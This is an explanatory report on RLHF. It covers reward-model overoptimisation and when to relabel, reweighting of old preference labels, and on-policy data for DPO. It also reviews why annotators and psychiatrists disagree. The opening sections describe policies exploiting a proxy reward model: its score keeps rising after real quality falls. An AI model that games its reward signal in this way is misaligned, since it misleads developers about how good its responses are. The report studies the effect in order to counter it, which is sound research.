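With invented values of 0.6 for a and 0.2 for b, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d is about 7.4, falls to 1.24 at a distance of 12, and is almost back to zero at 20. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a greater distance. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. A developer would therefore not need to relabel sooner just because the policy was larger, although two sizes are weak evidence. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

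The formula also gives an estimate of what relabelling is worth. Suppose the developer splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d (a − b log d) + b d log k

Fresh labels therefore add b d log k. With the invented values and a total distance of 20, one round gains almost nothing, two rounds gain 2.8, four gain 5.6 and eight gain 8.3. Every doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight, which takes four extra rounds of labelling instead of one. The average gain per unit of distance, a − b log d, also falls as a round goes on, so relabelling well before the peak is better than waiting for it, if the developer can afford the extra labelling.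 Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds.

The training of Llama 2 suggests that later rounds may help less than this calculation predicts. The gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, even when the scores were almost identical, whereas Meta's annotators were increasingly unsure which response was better. If later labels are noisier, a and b will not stay constant, and the gain from each extra round will shrink faster.

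How many labels each round needs is also unclear. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model barely beat chance. Using four times as many labels improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same labels did no better than making one. They found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes in its review of their work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extended the curve to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With those methods, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and fell according to the curve's formula.

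The reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of responses peaks, so a developer can't use it to tell when quality has started to fall. People have to judge some current responses to find out, even if the developer isn't ready to train a new reward model. Meta did this with little extra work by having annotators compare responses from the new model with responses from the previous one during the next batch.

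### Getting more out of old labels

Relabelling takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to delay it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original labels but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

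w = [ π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) ] / [ π₀(y⁺ | x) π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the labelled responses. If both responses have become three times as probable, the pair counts nine times as much. If both have become half as probable, it counts a quarter as much. With unlimited labels, this would give the reward model that best fits the current policy's responses.

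The method worked well in tests that used a reward model in place of the human judge. On a summarisation task, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard RLHF and 73.6% of the time with the new method, which retrained the reward model twice. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three or four percentage points.

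Reweighting may account for only a small part of the improvement. Each time the method retrains the reward model, it also starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time, and changing the penalty without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The penalty change alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement seen with two retrainings.

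The weights in the language experiments were also nearly equal. Exact weights can vary so much that a few pairs dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that had become a million times less probable kept about 98.6% of its weight. The experiments support the changes as a whole but are weak evidence for the theory behind the weights.

Reweighting the old labels can't help with the 1,500-word answer in the example, because no labelled answers are that long. It could help a policy whose typical answers have grown from 150 words to 280, since the old labels cover some answers of that length. It may therefore let a developer relabel less often, but people still have to judge new responses once the policy leaves the range of the old ones. The method also requires the probability of each labelled response under the model that wrote it, which Meta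 would have had trouble supplying for the public datasets it mixed in.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a mathematical limit on the harm from old labels. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of responses that annotators labelled. C is a coverage coefficient, which equals 1 when the current policy produces that same distribution and grows as the policy moves away from it. C is the square root of the average, over the labelled distribution, of the squared ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under that distribution.

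Suppose that 10% of the labelled answers are long and the rest are short, and that the policy now writes long answers 90% of the time without changing in any other way. Then

C = √( 0.9²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9 ) ≈ 2.8

If √L is 0.05, the policy's average reward could be off by as much as 0.14. If only 1% of the labelled answers were long, C would be 9 and the limit on the error would be 0.45, almost half the scale. If none were long, C would be infinite and the theorem would put no limit on the error.

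The bound describes a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. It still helps a developer decide which labels to buy, because more labels of the old kind can reduce L, but only labels on current responses reduce C. The effects of new prompts and a changed policy on C also multiply. If new prompts contribute a factor of 2 and new responses a factor of 3, C can be as high as 6, so a developer who moves to harder prompts while the model is improving, as Meta did, has more reason to relabel. Tang and colleagues do not derive a schedule or a number of labels from the bound. A developer also usually can't measure L, because preference labels record which response was preferred but not its true reward.

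### When the model's own responses are a poor choice

Although this evidence favors buying labels on the current policy's responses, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found exceptions in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers trained three models for two rounds each. In each round, a model learned either from its own current responses or from an existing public set of responses to the same kind of prompts. A model called PairRM supplied all the preference labels, so the judge stayed the same when the source of the responses changed.

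The table gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat prompts, after an adjustment for the length of the responses.

| Responses used for training | Llama-3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
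| Own, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always gained more from training on its own responses than on existing ones. Zephyr gained more from existing responses at first, but after a round of training on them, it did much better with its own. Phi-2 did slightly better with existing responses throughout, though its scores are so low that the differences may be noise.

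Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the model rarely writes a good response, so it learns little about what people want from comparisons of its own attempts and needs a diverse set of examples. In the second, it writes good responses some of the time and benefits from comparisons between high-quality ones. To test whether the quality of the responses mattered or the model that wrote them, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the existing set. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the existing set. In the second round, after training on the existing set, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more of the existing set and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Quality therefore explains much of the benefit in the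 second round, but Zephyr's own responses had a further advantage.

These results are consistent with Meta's decision. Llama 2-Chat's responses were often competitive with human demonstrations before Meta began its main effort on preference labels, so its position was closer to Llama-3's than to Phi-2's. Meta also started training its reward models on public comparisons while it collected its own, an order similar to the one that worked best for Zephyr. Finally, Meta needed current labels to keep a separate reward model accurate, and DPO does not use one.

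The exceptions matter more for an intricate task that a model can barely do. If the model misreads the contract in every memo it writes, having lawyers rank those memos each week wastes their time, and the model would learn more from comparisons of memos written by people or better models. Sun and colleagues propose a test for when to switch to the model's own responses. A judge compares them with the existing responses to the same prompts, and the developer should switch if the model's own win more than half the time. The test identified the better choice in most of their experiments, but it failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses.

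PairRM made these comparisons at almost no cost. Human judges would need about 200 independent comparisons to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split, assuming one judgment per pair. That is a modest expense for chat responses, but with twenty-page memos, lawyers would have to read 8,000 pages before labelling any pairs for training.

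## Why annotators disagreed in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets

Meta's annotators agreed less often when two responses were of similar quality. Disagreement was common before Llama 2, even on short tasks. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI asked annotators to choose the best of four short texts written by a language model. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The annotators agreed 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 38% of the time on cheerful continuations of stories. The researchers, who had designed both tasks, agreed with each other only slightly more than 60% of the time.

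On the summaries, the annotators agreed with each other more often than with the researchers (46% against 38%). The samples were small, but the gap suggests that the annotators had their own standard. Another sign is that they preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to bring annotators' standards closer to the researchers' own. They gave annotators paid training, regular feedback and a shared chat room, and asked them to choose between two summaries instead of four. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of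 the time. For InstructGPT in 2022, which covered a much wider range of tasks, agreement between annotators was 72.6% among those who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group who had not.

### Whether the disagreement is random error

The simplest explanation is that every pair has a better response and annotators sometimes fail to spot it. Stiennon and colleagues' figures allow a test of this view. Let a be the chance that an annotator is right. If two annotators make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

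a² + (1 − a)² = 0.72

This gives a ≈ 0.83. The majority of three such annotators is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 0.92

If the majority is right 92% of the time and a researcher is right 83% of the time, they should make the same choice 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77% agreement, compared with 72% between a researcher and a single annotator.

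The prediction is close, but differences in taste would produce the same numbers. If neither summary in a pair were the right answer, and 83% of people preferred one and 17% the other on every pair, two people chosen at random would still agree 72% of the time. A majority of three would still match a random researcher 78% of the time. The test therefore supports the idea that annotators judged independently, but it can't show whether the minority was mistaken.

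Many of the disagreements must have been on pairs where most annotators would favor the same response, because the majority of three annotators did better than a single annotator. If everyone agreed on 44% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two annotators would also agree 72% of the time, but taking the majority of three would not help, because on an evenly split pair the majority is as random as a single annotator's choice.

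The researchers' own labels are better evidence of error. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Often, one of them had probably missed something that the other could point out. One may also have persuaded the other without pointing out a real mistake.

How a developer should handle disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators make random errors, collecting more labels on each pair makes the majority more likely to be right. If they have different tastes, more labels only give a better estimate of how many people hold each preference, and a model trained on the majority's choice will keep disappointing the same minority.

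### What the annotators disagreed about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read the disputed pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. They used the individual labels from two datasets of open-ended chat prompts, most of them from real users.

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair directly, chose a winner or declared a tie, and recorded whether the winner was significantly or slightly better. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences, reports that two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more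 as a significant one.

A pair counted as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of the preferences was significant. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so agreement was well above chance in both but far from perfect. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, so a developer who downloaded it would have seen more agreement among the annotators than there was.

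The difference between 39% and 24% does not show that HelpSteer2's annotators were better. They scored each response separately, which often produces ties, and the number of annotators per pair also varied. The rates also do not rule out random error. If four annotators are each right 83% of the time, they will fail to agree unanimously on 52% of pairs. The evidence against random error comes from the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified. The table lists these causes with the share of contested pairs that each one affected.

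| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
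| Refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word list of considerations and a 53-word reply saying that it depends on the person. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but many people want shorter ones.

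Unclear prompts affected about a fifth of the contested pairs. For example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The rating guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024) reserve the top mark for a response that is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Two annotators can both apply this rule correctly and still disagree because they read the prompt differently. A request for a memo on a supply contract has the same problem if it omits whether the client wants to leave the contract or keep it.

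Factual errors and broken outputs played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and that over 75% of it involves factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt.

These percentages are based on few examples. The researchers developed their list of causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, and with 100 pairs, a share of 24% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

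The method may also undercount errors. A false statement is harder to notice than a difference in length, and a reader who misses it may attribute the disagreement to style. Many pairs on which annotators agree must also differ in length, so it would help to know how much more common such differences are in pairs on which they disagree. On complex tasks, errors are harder to find and probably cause a larger share of the disagreement. Expertise does not remove the other causes, since specialists such as psychiatrists can also disagree about what a good answer is.

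Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found more signs of error with a different method in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They took 21 general principles for chatbots and had GPT-4o decide which of two responses followed each principle better. In some pairs the principles conflicted, so annotators could reasonably disagree about which response was better. In others, one or more principles favoured one response and none favoured the other. Human annotators chose the response that no principle favoured in 28.9% of these pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about harmlessness, and in 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset.

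Those percentages probably overstate human error. When GPT-4o chose the better response, it contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, since the consensus consisted of its own judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from another developer, contradicted it 9.3% and 6.9% of the time. Some of the human "errors" may therefore be disagreements with GPT-4o. The annotators had also never received these 21 principles as instructions.

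### Why reward models score contested pairs decisively

When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model should give the responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset and found that the gap between the two scores was almost as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For a model trained to predict the average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, the gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response and 1.34 points when some significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. When most annotators called it a tie, the gap was 0.86 points.

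Majority voting explains part of this. A vote of three to one produces the same training label as a vote of four to none, and the Bradley-Terry loss for that label keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. If the developer trains on all four votes instead, the loss is lowest when the gap reflects the three-to-one split.

On MultiPref, training on every annotator's label made the Bradley-Terry reward model less confident in general, but no better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. Its average confidence in its own choice fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed which response was better, and from 66% to 58% on pairs they agreed were ties.

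Suppose, for example, that 70% of lawyers prefer longer memos and 70% prefer memos with many headings. A reward model that learns the effect of each trait separately will add about 0.85 to the score for each, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. A long memo with many headings then scores 1.7 higher than a short one with few headings, which predicts a win rate of about 84%. But if the same 70% of lawyers prefer both traits, the true win rate is still 70%. The model overestimates it by counting the same lawyers' preferences twice. It could avoid this mistake by learning how the traits combine, but that requires enough labels on memos that have both.

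A decisive score for the majority's choice is arguably harmless when the user can easily ask for a different answer. The policy has to write something, and if 75% of users want a short answer, always writing one will please more people than varying the length. Users who want a longer version can ask for it. The argument is weaker when the model could have asked a question first, or when a wrong guess wastes an hour of the user's time.

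Evaluations can also discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on the same datasets. In MultiPref, it declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. They then examined the 50 prompts their method rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by AI judges. In six of these, the task was unclear and one of the models asked for clarification. That model lost in five of the six. Six cases are very few, but they suggest that a developer who relies on such a benchmark may train models to guess.

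### A reward model that predicts disagreement

Zhang and colleagues' alternative to a single score, a distributional reward model, gives each response a mean m and a standard deviation s. The mean describes how good people find the response on average, and the standard deviation describes how much their opinions vary. When an annotator compares responses A and B, the difference between their rewards follows a normal distribution with

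mean = m_A − m_B

variance = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

Here ρ is the correlation between an annotator's opinions of the two responses. During training, the researchers set it higher for pairs that more annotators had called a tie, because people tend to give similar responses similar rewards.

The model then maps each difference to one of the labels that annotators use. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. Likewise, a difference between −1.5 and −0.5 is a slight preference for B, and one below −1.5 is a significant preference for B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label is close to the actual share among the annotators.

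Suppose two memos have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of lawyers will call a tie and fewer than 1% will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two memos. A Bradley-Terry model would give a reward gap of zero in both cases.

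The table compares this approach with standard reward models. Accuracy is the share of preference labels that the model predicted correctly. Detection is the chance that the model ranks a random strongly contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.50. The five-level classifier predicts how many annotators will give a response each mark from 1 to 5, which requires separate ratings like those in HelpSteer2.

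| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-level classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The distributional model was as accurate as the standard ones and better at detecting disagreement. Size alone did not improve detection, as two much larger standard reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 for it on MultiPref.

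The information in the labels seems to matter more. An earlier version of the idea also predicted a mean and a standard deviation, but it ignored ties, treated slight and significant preferences alike, and assumed that opinions of the two responses were independent. On MultiPref, it scored 0.549 for detection and had an accuracy of only 53.3%. Ties make up much of what such a method discards. *ResponseRank* also leaves ties out of its training, and counts about 26% of MultiPref's labels as ties after removing very long responses.

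A detection score of 0.615 is modest, since the model would rank almost four in ten such comparisons incorrectly. The model could help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but it would be too unreliable to use alone for deciding which ones to discard. Zhang and colleagues leave training a policy on distributional rewards to future work, so their results do not show whether users would get better answers.

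### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Having annotators label the same pair twice can help separate passing errors from lasting differences in taste. Suppose two annotators agree on 72% of pairs, and each repeats their own label 90% of the time. If they had identical preferences and differed only through random slips, they would agree 90% of the time. Agreement of 72% would require opposite preferences on about 22% of pairs. If they repeated their own labels only 72% of the time, slips would explain all of the disagreement. A repeated label can still be wrong, since an annotator may overlook the same mistake twice.

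Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of research on opinion surveys to argue that some labels do not reflect any preference. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Such responses are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, although they have no opinion.

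Constructed preferences are a less extreme case, in which people form a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a small change in wording or order can change the result. In classic experiments, people chose one option over another but rated the rejected one higher when they judged the two separately. Such reversals could make a dataset of comparisons, such as MultiPref, differ from one built on separate ratings, such as HelpSteer2, even if the same people labelled both.

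Repeated questions can miss disagreements over what a word means, because each annotator may apply their own meaning consistently. For example, one may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues say personalised models would be the wrong remedy for this disagreement because clearer instructions could resolve it.

The first test used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 candidate pairs, the same person had rated very similar items at least 15 points apart. This 20% rate overstates how inconsistent the annotators were, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator had scored two different answers, which may have deserved different scores.

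The strictest version of the test, which required the same prompt, response and model, left 44 cases. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could be seen as balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, one as a genuine but unsettled preference, and four as mistakes in doing the task, such as a high score for a response that only repeated the prompt.

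These cases show that some people give very different scores to the same text, but the classification of the cases is less certain. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine a real preference about its content, so all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk predictably ended up in that group. They also studied only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

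The second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24% for a pair asking for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 22% for a pair about software security, and 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One person rated one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0. The lower rate for the Goldman Sachs pair suggests that wording matters more when the subject is technical or alarming. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and an annotator may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

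*PluriHarms* also covers only English prompts and annotators in the United States, who judged prompts instead of responses. An annotator comparing two concrete responses has more information, so these rates may not apply to ordinary preference labels.

### Whether to remove inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer removed the least consistent annotators. They sorted the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

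inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected from random sets of the same annotator's ratings

A value near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. According to the paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

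The detailed results suggest a smaller effect than the headline figure of 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators from either the more consistent half or the less consistent half, and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. The verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. These counts add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. In that case, removing the less consistent half would change about 11% of the verdicts. Some verdicts would probably change whichever half was removed, and the researchers did not test removing a random half.

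There is a good argument that removing inconsistent annotators corrects a bias. Someone who answers carelessly gives an average rating of about 50. If careful annotators rate a prompt at 80 and one annotator in five is careless, the average falls to 74, and removing the careless annotators restores it to 80. Careless annotators would appear more permissive than the rest on harmful prompts, as the inconsistent half did, but stricter on harmless prompts, where they would raise an average of 20 to 26. Checking the harmless prompts separately could therefore show whether the inconsistent annotators were careless or had a more permissive standard.

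The study's measure of inconsistency could lead to the opposite mistake, removing careful annotators. Prompts on the same theme are not equally harmful, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another rates them at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. The variances are 800 and 50. If random sets of each annotator's ratings have a variance of 800, their inconsistency scores are 1 and 0.06. The filter would remove the first annotator, who may have noticed that some of the requests were innocent, and keep the second, who treated the whole theme as dangerous. It would also raise the average harm rating, which is what Ghafouri and colleagues observed.

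Demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter would probably not exclude any one social group, but it could still exclude people who judge in a particular way. On this evidence, developers should not use the measure to remove annotators, at least until someone has compared it with repeated ratings of identical items.

Even a better filter might not improve the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not help, and that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include. Their annotators had already passed a training stage, and the team dismissed the weakest performers, so a less selective project might gain more from filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency improves reward models.

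They recommend that developers show annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this adds 5–10% to the work. The check would suit short chat responses well, but it is harder to use for intricate tasks, because a lawyer who has spent two hours on a twenty-page memo would probably recognise it and repeat the earlier verdict from memory.

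## Disagreement among psychiatrists rating AI mental health advice

Many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were about length, format or unclear prompts. A developer might expect specialists to agree more often, because they share the same training and know which mistakes matter. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this expectation with three certified psychiatrists.

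The researchers wrote prompts in which an imagined user describes problems such as hopelessness, hallucinations or heavy drinking, with varying severity and directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 responses. The psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes. Each then independently rated every response on eight factors, without knowing which model had produced it. A rubric defined each score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for each factor.

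The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist, Krippendorff's alpha, and the average mark that each psychiatrist (A, B and C) gave.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
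| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues treat an intraclass correlation below 0.40 as poor, and all eight correlations are below that. The correlation for all factors pooled is 0.269, so real differences between responses account for only about 27% of the variance in the marks.

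### What the low figures mean

The lowest figures are for boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional. A's average mark was 1.69 points higher than C's on a five-point scale. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A's marks ranged from 3 to 5.

Jafari and colleagues describe the alpha of −0.203 as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. A constant gap in strictness also makes alpha negative, even when the psychiatrists don't rank the responses in opposite orders. If A gave every response a 4, B a 3 and C a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although nobody had ranked one response above another. The psychiatrists mostly disagreed about how high the standard should be. The intraclass correlation for boundaries is slightly above zero, which means their marks tended weakly to rise and fall together.

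Some of that gap may come from the rubric. It reserves a 4 for responses with a "clear role statement", and describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and also overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A response that recommends professional help, diagnoses nothing and never mentions that it comes from an AI fits neither description. C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

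A low intraclass correlation can also result from responses that are all of similar quality. If V is the variance between responses and W is the variance between raters' marks for the same response, the correlation is V / (V + W). With V at 0.27 and W at 0.73, the correlation is 0.27. If the responses differed twice as widely in quality, V would be 1.08 and the correlation would be 0.60, even though the raters disagreed just as much. In a real example from Bobak, Barr and O’Malley (2018), *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient*, the same two raters used the same scoring tool on recordings of medical appointments from three studies, and the correlations were 0.821, 0.295 and 0.644.

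The psychiatrists' marks were mostly high, so a narrow range of quality probably lowered their correlations. *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same effect among nine health experts. Their correlation was 0.93 across responses from two chatbots and a set of standard leaflets, but lower within each source, where the responses were more alike. But a narrow range cannot explain the 1.69-point gap, because that gap is between marks for the same responses.

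### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings were complete, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes about how they had judged the responses.

Psychiatrist A put safety first and usually passed a response that avoided harm, even if it offered little else. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold response would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context, since advice that suits one community may be wrong for another. C also thought responses must explicitly state the chatbot's limits, because it has little information about a user's circumstances.

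These outlooks fit much of the table, but the psychiatrists explained their marks only afterwards, so their original reasoning may have been less tidy. The paper's rubric defines a 5 on severity as "no foreseeable harm", yet Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high marks for severity and likelihood of harm to mean that C saw more danger than the others did. If C followed the rubric, C saw the least danger of the three and was strict mainly about empathy and disclaimers.

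Differences in outlook matter more when the stakes are high. The researchers measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a response's three marks and their mean. Marks of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44, and marks of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. The average deviation was 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 for those about ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

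Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be. For example, one psychiatrist might accept a reply that contains little more than a crisis line number, while another might expect the chatbot to end the conversation. But psychiatrists disagreed just as much about psychosis. Responses about hallucinations had a deviation of 0.602, slightly above the figure for suicidal thoughts, so the abstract is wrong to rank suicide and self-harm above every other category. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

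### How an average can reward an answer that nobody would choose

Suppose a user writes that nothing has felt worth doing for weeks. One clinician prefers a directive reply, which urges the user to book an appointment and gives a crisis number. Another prefers an exploratory reply, which asks what has changed and lets the user talk. A third reply gives the crisis number and adds a stock question about the user's feelings. The clinicians rate each reply from 1 to 5.

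| Reply | Directive clinician | Exploratory clinician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Exploratory | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Some of each | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A policy trained on the averages would learn to write the mixed reply, although each clinician prefers a different one. If the clinicians gave preference labels instead of marks, they would split one to one on every pair, and a Bradley-Terry reward model would score all three replies equally. The developer's method of combining judgments therefore affects which reply wins. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that no method of combining differing preferences is neutral between values.

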